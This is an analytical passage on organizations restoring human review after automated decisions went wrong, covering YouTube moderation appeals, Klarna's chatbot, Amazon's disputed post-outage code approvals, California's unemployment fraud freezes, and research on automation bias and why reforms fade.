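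Appeals are better evidence of error. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and reinstated videos from 41,000 to 161,000. Appeals grew about as fast as removals, so people were hardly more likely to appeal a removal, but their appeals succeeded about twice as often.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reinstated per 1,000 removed |
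|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% | 4.0 |
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 6.7 |
| Apr–Jun 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 14.1 |
| Jul–Sep 2022 | 5.6 million | 271,000 | 29,000 | 11% | 5.2 |
| Jul–Sep 2023 | 8.1 million | 420,749 | 26,483 | 6% | 3.3 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. They are approximate because people have 30 days to appeal, so some appeals and reinstatements are for videos removed in an earlier quarter. The 2019 figures come from Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) and predate a correction YouTube made to its appeals data that June.

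The 161,000 reinstated videos are close to a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, because fewer than 3% of removals were appealed and many people whose harmless videos were removed probably didn't appeal. The total was almost certainly far below 5.7 million, the figure produced by applying the 50% success rate to all 11.4 million removals, since appeals are not a random sample. The errors were probably concentrated where YouTube had accepted lower accuracy. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

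### The return of the moderators

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. He described the machines as less precise than people (Tubefilter, 2020). The Financial Times wrote that the removals included "a significant proportion that broke no rules" (quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, 2020).

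YouTube's return to human review counts as a reversal because Mohan linked it to the removal of too many videos, but some reviewers would have come back anyway. A month earlier, YouTube had said that as reviewers became able to work again, it was already assigning them to the areas where they could help most. Unlike the agencies, it had not narrowed the range of cases sent to human review to save money, and its managers had always described its reliance on automation as a response to the pandemic.

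It is much harder to tell how many reviewers came back and what they now check. YouTube's quarterly reports give the share of removed videos that software detected first, but this is a poor measure of human review. The share was 95% in the spring of 2020, when many reviewers were absent, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). It was 93% two years later, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*, and 95.5% in the third quarter of 2023. It barely changes because software has always found most of the videos, whether or not a person then decides if they should be removed.

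In 2020 YouTube wrote that its software "sends" flagged videos to human reviewers. YouTube's *California Assembly Bill 587 Transparency Report*, which covers the third quarter of 2023, says moderators "may" review a video to confirm the decision. The difference in wording is weak evidence that YouTube's practice changed, but the later version would allow the software to remove many videos on its own.

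### Appeals and removals since 2022

By the third quarter of 2022, only 11% of appeals succeeded, based on figures in ThePrint's *YouTube removed 5.6 million videos during July-September for violating community guidelines* (2022). A year later the rate was 6%. YouTube first reported 31,183 reinstatements for that quarter, then lowered the number to 26,483 in May 2024 because of a fault in its reporting system.

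Reinstatements per 1,000 removals had fallen below their pre-pandemic level, which suggests that YouTube was making fewer mistakes, perhaps because of better software, more human review or both. But the proportion of removals that people appealed had nearly doubled, from 2.7% in early 2020 to 5.2%, and the extra appeals may have been weaker. YouTube's appeal reviewers may also have become stricter. They are senior reviewers who did not make the original decision, according to YouTube's *Transparency Report*, but they apply YouTube's rules, and in 2023 they had about 4,600 appeals a day to review.

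Appeals also come after the harm and help only people who ask, as Robodebt's reassessments did. Human review before removal also protects people who don't appeal, such as a child who posted a harmless dance video and has never heard of the appeals form. A good appeals rate therefore doesn't show that YouTube restored the review it cut.

The number of removals has climbed again since falling to 4.4 million in the second quarter of 2022. It reached 6.48 million in the first quarter of 2023 and 8.1 million in the third. YouTube reported 9.46 million for a later quarter, of which software detected 96.5% first. Google's *Transparency Center* lists more than 20.7 million for the second half of 2025, or about 10.3 million a quarter, close to the 2020 record.

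YouTube's reviewers would have had more than twice as many removals to check in late 2025 as in the spring of 2022. More uploads could account for much of the increase, so it is not proof that human review has faded. But unless YouTube added reviewers or sped up each check, people must have looked at a smaller share of removals. The company could settle the question by publishing the percentage of removed videos that a person assessed before removal, and the results of checking a random sample of the rest.

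### Klarna's return to human customer service

Klarna, a buy-now-pay-later company, stopped hiring anyone except engineers in December 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. By May 2024, its chatbot, which uses OpenAI's technology, was handling two-thirds of customer service requests. Klarna said the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents, but that figure doesn't measure how well it solved customers' problems.

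In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that this approach had led to lower quality and that the company was recruiting people again (Ivanova 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He presented the change as a matter of brand, and Gizmodo quotes him as saying customers needed to know that "there will be always a human if you want". *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* (Fisher 2025) quotes him as calling investment in the quality of human support "the way of the future for us".

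It is not certain that Klarna was adding people, though the coverage made it sound that way. Klarna already paid outside firms for a few thousand human agents. EMARKETER and McKay's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* both describe the new recruits as replacements for them, and McKay reports that Klarna was testing an "Uber-type" arrangement for remote workers. If Klarna hired 1,000 people and ended contracts for 1,000 outsourced agents, its payroll would grow but customers would have the same number of people to talk to. Better agents might still give better service.

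Klarna's total headcount is therefore a poor guide to its customer service, and published accounts of it differ. Gizmodo reports that the workforce had fallen from 3,800 to 2,000 by 2024. According to Fisher, the company suggested AI could help it cut its workforce by more than half, so the 2,000 may have been a target. Either way, the count would leave out the outsourced agents.

Klarna announced a plan and a pilot in 2025. To show a lasting increase in human service, it would have to report how many agents it had before and after, including outsourced ones, and what share of conversations reached them. Waiting times would also matter, because a promise that a person is always available means little if the queue is an hour long, as callers to Australia's welfare helpline found.

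Customer service is also only loosely a form of human review. A chatbot makes a decision when it refuses to correct a disputed charge, but not when it gives someone a payment's due date. A human agent who takes over the conversation can override the refusal, but the customer usually has to ask for the agent, so Klarna's human service works more like YouTube's appeals than like a reviewer who checks cases before decisions take effect. Klarna said its service had got worse, not that the chatbot had made wrong decisions. The decline may have included errors but may have been mostly about tone.

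### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In early March 2026 Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents within a week. In one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, devoted part of a weekly operations meeting to the problem. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the Financial Times saw internal documents and reported that Amazon would now require a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

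Amazon denies this, and its version differs from the leaked documents on almost every point.

| Question | Internal documents, as journalists reported them | Amazon's public account |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to the outages? | "GenAI-assisted changes" were a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI |
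| Did Amazon add approvals for AI-assisted changes? | Yes, by senior engineers | No, such reports are false |
| Did it tighten controls at all? | Yes, temporarily, on about 335 critical systems | It updated its internal guidance |

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) presents both accounts. The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the briefing document, reported that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion could mean that Amazon wanted to hide the cause, or that the early draft was wrong about it. Treadwell also acknowledged in a note to staff that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

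Amazon said in a blog post that only one of the incidents involved AI. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let one person's mistake spread too far. Those systems do seem to have contributed, but the error began with an AI tool's bad advice, so it is odd to call it unrelated to AI. Amazon also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

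The same argument had taken place three weeks earlier, when the Financial Times reported that Kiro, one of Amazon's AI coding tools, had caused two outages at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. Amazon replied that the only outage was a brief interruption to one service in one region, caused by misconfigured access controls, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

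The two versions of the March changes may be partly compatible. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the temporary controls covered the systems that handle functions such as ordering and payment. Treadwell wrote that they would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. That friction could apply to all code, whether a person or AI wrote it. Amazon could then truthfully deny having a special rule for engineers who use AI while still making those engineers wait longer to release their work.

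If the approval rule existed as reported, it created a review band, because it specified which changes a second person had to approve before they took effect. It would differ from the agencies' cases because an engineer was already involved in every AI-assisted change. If the rule applied only to code the tool had written, it would not have covered the incident that Amazon admits to, in which a person acted on the tool's advice.

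Amazon has a strong financial reason to pay for such reviews, because it loses the sales itself during an outage. If a senior engineer's check costs $100 and a six-hour outage costs an assumed $10 million, checking pays for itself if it prevents one such outage per 100,000 changes. The obstacle is more likely to be senior engineers' time, since they have other work and waiting for their approval delays everyone else's. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the preceding months, though the first round mostly affected middle managers.

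Amazon says there was never such a rule. The wider controls were due to last 90 days, so they should have ended around June 2026. Treadwell wrote that Amazon would meanwhile invest in "more durable solutions, including both deterministic and agentic safeguards", according to The HR Digest. These are fixed automatic checks and AI agents, so Amazon planned from the start to return at least part of the extra checking to software. An AI agent that relied on the same outdated wiki could approve the same mistake the engineer made.

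## What added human review corrected, missed and cost

Organizations that bring reviewers back usually announce how many they have hired or how many cases the reviewers see. They seldom count the errors the reviewers correct, which may be few. Michigan later withdrew many of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator, and SBA loan officers paid applicants whose own files showed they were ineligible. Experiments on how people treat a computer's advice help explain such results and give some idea of when a reviewer is worth paying for.

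### How people treat a computer's advice

Automation bias means deferring to a system and missing errors that one had the information to catch. Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit of discounting a system after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still more accurate than the person who would replace it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, describes both. That reviewers can make either mistake is one more reason not to judge them by how often they overrule the computer.

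To tell whether advice changed someone's mind, an experimenter needs the answer the person gave before seeing it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, collects that answer. Participants classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, then see a recommendation, which may be wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst. An agency that records only the final decision cannot tell whether a reviewer independently agreed with the computer or deferred to it.

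Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI designed to be fair or one that discriminated. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025).

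An earlier account of the same study by the EU Policy Lab (2024) says that participants largely ignored the advice and followed their own prejudices, such as a belief that some nationalities are more reliable. That fits the 55% agreement with the AI if each decision was a choice between two people, since random choices would have agreed half the time. Reviewers like these would not have removed discrimination from the decisions and would have added some of their own.

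A University of Washington experiment, described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, gave participants five candidates, four of them equally qualified, and asked them to pick three to interview. They chose once without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased suggestions. Their choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions. One remedy the researchers tried reduced the bias by 13%.

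Who the reviewers are matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks and asked them about things they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used specialists on tasks from their own work. But the professionals in Italy and Germany were also working in their own field, and they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so expertise is not enough. Incentives may matter as much, since people paid by the task gain from hurrying, as did SBA's loan officers, who had hourly targets.

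### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that human oversight often makes matters worse. His 2021 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by computer, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them depend on people being able to spot an algorithm's mistakes, and Green thinks the evidence mostly contradicts this.

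London police officers checking facial recognition matches judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often depart from defendants' risk scores, but typically to detain people the tool would release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's reasoning can make people trust it more when it is wrong. Green also notes that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

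His other criticism is that the reviewer shields a bad system and the people who chose it from blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when critics objected. SBA similarly counted team leaders as second reviewers even though they could not open the files. The 2017 changes to Robodebt had a similar effect, reassuring the Ombudsman while the department kept averaging incomes.

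Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then win public approval. Under this proposal, an agency should not use an algorithm that violates rights or doesn't suit the decision, even with human reviewers. For Robodebt, this process would have raised the question of whether averaged income could prove a debt, which officers reviewing individual cases had no power to settle.

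### When reviewers do help

Green concedes that the record is mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child neglect and abuse, an evaluation found that staff had overridden many of its errors. He also accepts that people do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the computer's. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* goes further, citing recent work in real institutions as evidence that professional judgement can correct an algorithm.

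Some researchers think human oversight can work, despite evidence much like Green's. In their own experiment, described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers want the law to require tests of oversight, which in practice is close to what Green proposes. The evidence on explanations is also unsettled. Green found that they did not help, whereas *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment with parole decisions, supports the use of fairness explanations.

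Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, so a reviewer cannot look up the answer. In hiring, people may not even agree on what the right answer is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this makes it hard to show that the system swayed a reviewer, because overseers under the EU's AI Act are meant to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and discrimination law depends heavily on context.

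But most of the errors in the benefit cases were factual. A payslip or an employer's records can show whether Ms H had a job in December 2010. To correct such an error, an officer only needs information the computer lacked. So Green's pessimism seems right for risk scores but too strong for debts, provided somebody gets the records.

The hiring experiments varied the advice, not the reviewers' time or authority. For those, the evidence comes mainly from the agencies themselves.

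### Why a wider band can correct fewer errors

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a day and reviews 5% of them, at 30 minutes each. The 500 reviews take 250 staff hours. After a scandal, it decides to review 20%, or 2,000 cases a day, which would take 1,000 hours. If it hires nobody, its staff still finish 500 a day, so the queue grows by 1,500 a day and reaches 45,000 after 30 days. A person whose case joins the queue then waits 90 days for staff to finish the cases ahead of it.

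Keeping up would take another 750 hours a day, or 100 more reviewers working seven and a half hours each. Recruiting and training them takes time, and the queue grows meanwhile. A manager can act faster by cutting each review to seven and a half minutes, so that the same 250 hours cover all 2,000 cases, or by clearing the queue in bulk, as SBA did with its flagged PPP loans. Either approach reduces the backlog that ministers and journalists ask about, but the missed errors come to light much later or never.

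If reviews get shorter, the agency can correct fewer errors than it did before the scandal. Suppose the original 500 cases contain 50 errors a day, and the 1,500 added cases, which are less doubtful, contain 30. If a half-hour review catches 80% of errors, the old arrangement corrected 40 a day. If a seven-and-a-half-minute review catches 40%, the new one corrects 32, a fifth fewer, despite covering four times as many cases.

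Some agencies instead hold every case until someone has checked it, and the applicants then bear the cost of the queue.

### California's queue

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) pays the state's unemployment benefits. Before the pandemic, its staff handled about 2,300 claims a day by hand. In one week of August 2020, its software sent them an average of 24,147 a day, 40% of all new online claims. Richardson and Pahlka, who led a team the governor had sent to help, found that an experienced employee could finish only 24 a day (*Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations*, 2020). The backlog peaked that September at 1.7 million claims.

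Most of the manual work was checking identities, sometimes because an applicant had given a middle initial that was missing from federal records. From May to July, EDD reviewed 183,167 such cases and judged 804 people to be impostors. That is 0.44%, which the team's report misprints as 0.04%. Some of the 804 were probably genuine, since the state's appeals board overturned 53% of the identity decisions that claimants appealed. The count could also be too low. EDD believed that the tens of thousands of people who never replied were fraudsters too, but nobody could tell because the department had not opened all its mail.

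Richardson and Pahlka advised EDD to switch off the least useful flags until it had a better identity check. EDD delayed because it thought it wrong to relax fraud controls while handling so many applications. By Richardson and Pahlka's account, the delay sent hundreds of thousands more claims to staff. The California State Auditor (2021) warned that EDD might be delaying honest people with fraud checks it had not assessed for effectiveness.

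The queue also led to denied claims. EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims during the pandemic, nearly all because it had not received or could not process identity documents in time, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's budget adviser. About 200,000 people appealed, and 78% of them won.

### The freeze of January 2021

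Meanwhile, fraudsters had turned to a temporary federal benefit for self-employed people, which was easier to defraud because EDD had no payroll records to check. Around 1 January 2021, after a contractor's software had searched nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud, EDD suspended payments on 1.4 million of them. It did not begin notifying people until 6 January, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021).

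Most claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me, a company whose software compares a photo or video of the person with an identity document. Staff handled exceptions such as mismatched names or birth dates, so the requirement expanded identity checks more than it expanded human review. It does show what happens when an agency starts checking before it pays instead of afterwards.

Of the 1.4 million people suspended, EDD sent about 1.1 million to ID.me, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. By 16 February, 415,848 had passed, the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2021) told a member of the state assembly. At least 600,000 eventually passed, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022). That is 55% of the people sent to ID.me and 43% of everyone suspended. It is unclear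 what happened to the roughly 300,000 people who were not sent to ID.me.

The 500,000 who never passed were not all fraudsters. Some had already used up their benefits and had no reason to respond, and others probably gave up. An audit reported by LAist found that 20% of the people who tried to verify their identity through ID.me could not. In February 2021, EDD classed only about 67,000 of the claims as known or suspected fraud.

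The agency said it restored most payments within two or three days of learning that a claimant had passed the ID.me check, or within seven to ten days if staff had to look at the case. Those figures exclude the time claimants spent waiting for the notice and getting through ID.me. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that genuine claimants went several weeks without payment, and ABC10 reported that hundreds of thousands of people had received nothing for at least a month. Someone who lost payments on 31 December, passed on 28 January and got paid on 31 January would have waited three days by the agency's measure but a month in total.

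At California's average regular benefit of about $330 a week, a four-week delay for 600,000 people would have held up roughly $790 million. This is only a rough estimate because federal benefits differed. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested giving people three weeks' notice before suspending them. At the same weekly rate, that notice would have cost EDD another $66 million if the 67,000 suspected claims were the only fraudulent ones, and about $500 million if all 500,000 people who never passed were fraudsters still collecting.

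EDD could have learned much of this beforehand through a small trial, by asking a random 1,000 of the people flagged in January to verify their identity while it kept paying them. The trial would have shown that about half were genuine. In an earlier freeze of 350,000 bank cards, only 5% of the holders had confirmed their identity by February 2021, while 55% of the January group eventually did. Some of the other 95% may have been genuine, but the gap suggests that the two sets of flags differed greatly in quality.

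### Whether reviewers had the means to correct errors

| Reviewers | Information beyond the system's own | Power to change the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt officers handling disputes from 2017 | Payslips or bank statements, if the recipient had them | Yes | Six debts cut from $20,597 to $1,717 in total |
| Services Australia officers, 2022–2024 | The job seeker's excuse | Over the excuse, not the penalty | 964 unlawful cancellations |
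| Australian aged care assessors since November 2025 | An interview with the person | No | Cannot correct the algorithm |
| Dutch reviewers, 2013–2019 | Documents, though parents' replies were often missing | Yes, under an all-or-nothing rule | Families lost whole benefits over small faults |
| SBA loan officers from August 2020 | Applicants' documents, and tax records from 2021 | Yes, but team leaders could overrule them | Half of 40 suspicious payments were wrong |
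| Michigan investigators, 2013–2015 | Often only the same averaged wages | Yes | State later reversed 44% of findings |

These means depend on one another, so a lack of one limits what the others can achieve. If reviewers have the right records in half of the cases and use them properly in 80% of those, they can correct 40% of the errors. If they have no power to change the result, they correct none, however much time or training they have. The Services Australia officers had few cancellations to decide but could not have stopped any of them.

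Robodebt's officers came closest to having everything they needed, but only when a recipient disputed the debt and could find the records. Other well-documented corrections also came after the harm, such as the videos YouTube reinstated on appeal, the fraud findings Michigan withdrew and the Dutch reassessments, which left a backlog of objections. The benefit of review before a decision is harder to measure, because when an officer stops a false debt, there is no appeal or refund to count. An agency could measure it by recording the system's proposed result and the reviewer's final one for every case, then having someone else recheck a random sample against outside records.

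## Why some reversals last and others fade

Reviewers can correct errors only for as long as the organization employs them. For 11 years, staff at Michigan's unemployment agency have apparently examined the evidence behind fraud findings. The SBA began clearing flagged PPP loans in bulk four months after it started flagging them. Most of the other organizations made their changes too recently, or published too little about them, for anyone to be sure whether they will last.

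| Change | Trigger | What it rests on | Who bore the harm | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt: officers handle disputed debts, February 2017 | Complaints to the Ombudsman | Department procedure | Welfare recipients | Ended with the scheme |
| Robodebt: no debts from averaged income alone, November 2019 | Test case | Court declarations | Welfare recipients | Apparently still observed in 2026 |
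| Job seekers: cancellations paused, July 2024 | Legal advice | 2022 statute and the secretary's decisions | Job seekers | Two powers resumed in October 2026, with unclear human involvement |
| Aged care: assessors can refer doubtful results, July 2026 | Complaints | Department procedure | Older people | Still no override in late November 2026 |
| Dutch benefits: end of the all-or-nothing rule, October 2019 | Court changed its reading of the law | Case law | Families | Still in force |
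| Dutch benefits: reassessment of old cases | The scandal | Temporary redress scheme | Families | Assessments nearly finished, staff moving on |
| SBA disaster loans: staff review every application, August 2020 | Inspector general's warnings | Emails to staff | Taxpayers | Apparently kept until the program ended in May 2022 |
| PPP: flagged loans held for review, August 2020 | GAO's warning about fraud | SBA's internal plan | Taxpayers | About 1.7 million loans resolved without manual review |
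| Michigan: staff make fraud findings, August 2015 | False accusations | Agency practice, then a 2016 statute | Claimants | Apparently still followed |
| YouTube: moderators return, 2020 | Removal of harmless videos | Company policy | People who post videos | Share of removals reviewed is unpublished |
| Klarna: more human customer service, May 2025 | Poorer service | Company policy | Customers | Number of agents unclear |
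| Amazon: tighter controls on code, March 2026 | Outages | Temporary company controls | Amazon and its shoppers | Due to end around June 2026 |

Only the PPP row clearly shows an organization adding review and then dropping most of it. Even that case isn't strictly a reversal that faded, because PPP was a new program with no earlier human review to restore. The Dutch agency has cut manual work on final childcare awards, but it did so after getting better data from nurseries. Amazon's controls and the Dutch reassessments were temporary from the start.

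### Public attention

Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that the American public rarely concentrates on a domestic problem for long, even if it remains unsolved. At first only experts worry about it. Then dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. They gradually realize how much a solution would cost and that some of them benefit from the problem. They lose interest, and the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

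Downs thought this happened mainly to problems that hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population, and result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group. He thought the problem must also be dull, or have become so. Wrong welfare debts have all these traits. Few people received them, taxpayers expected to save money, and income calculations make dull news.

SBA and the Australian government narrowed the range of cases sent to human review while the public was still paying attention, which suggests that fading attention was not the main cause. SBA issued its first memo on clearing PPP codes in November 2020, a month after its inspector general had published alarming figures on its other loan program. The Australian government decided within about ten months of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report to remove aged care assessors' override power. People were still following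 Robodebt then, but as a story about debts. Fading attention might explain YouTube better, since its removals climbed again with much less press coverage, but no outsider knows whether its human review shrank.

Downs also claimed that the institutions and programs created at the height of public concern "almost always persist". *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this using 2,071 changes to US federal organizations between March 1933 and July 1982, recording whether each change created, replaced or abolished an organization. In five policy areas, including welfare and transportation, activity averaged 66% more after the busiest decade than before it. Governments tended to rebuild existing organizations. In commerce, replacements made up 76% of the changes in the 1940s, up from 38% in the 1930s.

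The 66% leaves out areas that were busiest in the 1930s, because the data do not go back further. One of these, public works, went from 16 changes in the 1930s to one in the 1960s and none in the 1970s. Peters and Hogwood also acknowledge that an organization can survive while its policy changes, which is the main difficulty in applying their result here. SBA's fraud risk board, for example, could meet for decades while its staff looked at fewer and fewer loans.

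### Organized interests

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that financial reforms weaken because investors are numerous and scattered, while financial firms are few, rich and cohesive. A crash gives an ambitious politician the chance to rally investors and pass a law. Once the crisis subsides, the firms regain their influence, regulators apply the law half-heartedly, and legislators eventually cut it back. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He traces it through two American laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, and notes that officials had already relaxed Dodd-Frank's rules on executive pay.

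PPP fits this account well. Lenders lobbied SBA to deal with the hold codes, and the taxpayers guaranteeing the loans had no comparable lobby. Coffee observes that even investors' usual representatives may side with the industry when limits on risk could reduce lending and jobs. Similarly, honest small businesses wanted the codes gone as much as their banks did.

Coffee's idea of half-hearted implementation also fits Australia's long-delayed Digital Protections Framework, but no industry seems to have lobbied against the framework. The employment department was waiting for another department's rules.

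Michigan's protection for unemployed people has survived, although they are at least as scattered as investors. The 2016 act also protects employers from penalties based only on a computer's finding, which gave an organized group a reason to support it. That may be part of why no one voted against it.

Some critics of reform argue that legislators write bad laws in the panic after a crash. Coffee agrees that such laws often contain flaws, but thinks legislators usually fix those flaws quickly in the later part of the cycle. So even on his theory, some of the retreat after a scandal corrects mistakes in the original laws.

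### Reforms that create their own defenders

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied six American reforms. Kelman (2008) summarizes the book approvingly in *How to sustain reforms*, but he is not a neutral reader because he helped lead one of the six, the procurement reforms of the 1990s. Most of the reforms lost much of their force, often without being repealed. In one such process, which Patashnik calls smothering, a reform stays on the books while new policies destroy its spirit.

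Reforms had the best chance of lasting if they changed institutions or the way officials made policy. Airline deregulation abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had defended the old system. It also bankrupted the airlines that had gained most from regulation, and new airlines emerged that depended on deregulation. The procurement reforms won over much of the career workforce but left most of the old interest groups in place.

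Patashnik and Zelizer add in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that opponents can repeal a law, deny it funding or pass new policies that leave it with no practical effect. They cite Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, who found that American laws were more likely to keep their original form if one party controlled the government when the laws passed.

Of the cases in the table, Michigan again comes closest to the pattern of a lasting reform. The state supreme court's 2022 ruling let people seek damages for false accusations, so lawyers now have a financial incentive to watch the agency, much as the new airlines had a reason to defend deregulation. SBA's emails created no such incentive. Australia's aged care system resembles smothering. The government withdrew none of the Royal Commission recommendations it had accepted, but it then passed an Act that ruled out a human decision in a new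 area.

Patashnik's theory explains less about neglect. Officials left the software unchanged after the 2022 amendment on payment cancellations, though nobody was trying to defeat the amendment.

### Learning and forgetting after serious errors

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) bases its theory on NASA, which added safety staff and gave them more status after the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986. Avoiding launch delays gradually became more important again, and the Columbia shuttle broke up in 2003.

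UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes how researchers tested the theory on every firm that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of 146 firms, 48 (33%) had a serious error, meaning they withdrew a drug for safety reasons, failed to get a new drug approved, or had to add a boxed warning to a label. The researchers measured attention to safety by clinical trials and the scientific articles about them, and attention to innovation by patent applications.

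After a serious error, firms ran more and larger trials, published more about the results and applied for significantly fewer patents. These effects shrank over time. Neither the university's summary nor Polidoro's *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016) gives the size of the effects or how long they lasted, so an agency could not use either to predict when its own caution will fade.

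Polidoro reports that firms whose drug failed to win approval were also more cautious with their other drugs. That suggests learning, though they may have run some of the extra trials only because the regulator wanted more evidence. The eight-year window is a bigger limitation, because a firm with an error in 2003 had little time left to forget it.

Firms forget as employees leave, managers reorganize and new executives arrive. Polidoro, in *Never Again… Until Next Time*, names complacency as the most common cause of forgetting, since people feel safe after a long period without errors. At the SBA, new leadership added one check and ended another. Under the Biden administration, the agency began checking tax records for disaster loans in April 2021, and two months later it stopped reviewing every PPP loan of $2 million or more.

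Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, turned this cycle into a simulation. Attention to safety rises when a serious error occurs. Between errors it shrinks at a rate proportional to its current level, so that after t months the amount left is

A(t) = A₀ × e^(−t/T)

where A₀ is the level just after the error and T sets how quickly people forget. If T were 24 months, an invented figure, 37% of the added attention would remain after two years and 14% after four. The simulation uses no new data and assumes forgetting from the outset, so it can't confirm that organizations forget. It does make clear what the assumption implies. If only a new disaster renews attention, every organization drifts back, and an organization that wants to avoid this needs some other regular reminder.

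### Five explanations

Writing a reversal into a statute seems to help it last, but the kind of rule matters. Michigan's act, the longest-lasting change in the table, includes the ban on prorating wages, and a lawyer can tell from a claimant's papers whether the agency has broken it. Australia's 2022 amendment required an official to consider whether a penalty was right, but no official did so for 27 months, and that kind of failure leaves no obvious trace. Court rulings, rather than statutes, ended Robodebt's averaging and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, and SBA's emails apparently held for 21 months with no law behind them.

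The effect of funding on whether reversals last is harder to test, because none of these organizations appears to have published the yearly cost of its added review. The Dutch redress unit employed many people for a temporary job. SBA enlarged its anti-fraud teams mainly to deal with problems left over from the pandemic. Michigan law requires an employee to be involved in every accusation, so a staff shortage would slow accusations without removing the safeguard.

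Outside bodies have examined nearly all the public programs in the table, but they seldom measured the amount or quality of review. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman praised progress on his office's recommendations while the department was still averaging incomes. Michigan's auditors counted missed fraud, which gives the agency a reason to accuse more people. SBA's inspector general did check reviewers' work, in samples of 40 payments and 176 loans, and found many failures. By then SBA had already paid out the money, and it refused to promise manual review in future programs. Such checks have exposed weak review more than they have prevented it. They might do more if they took place every year and covered both missed fraud and false accusations.

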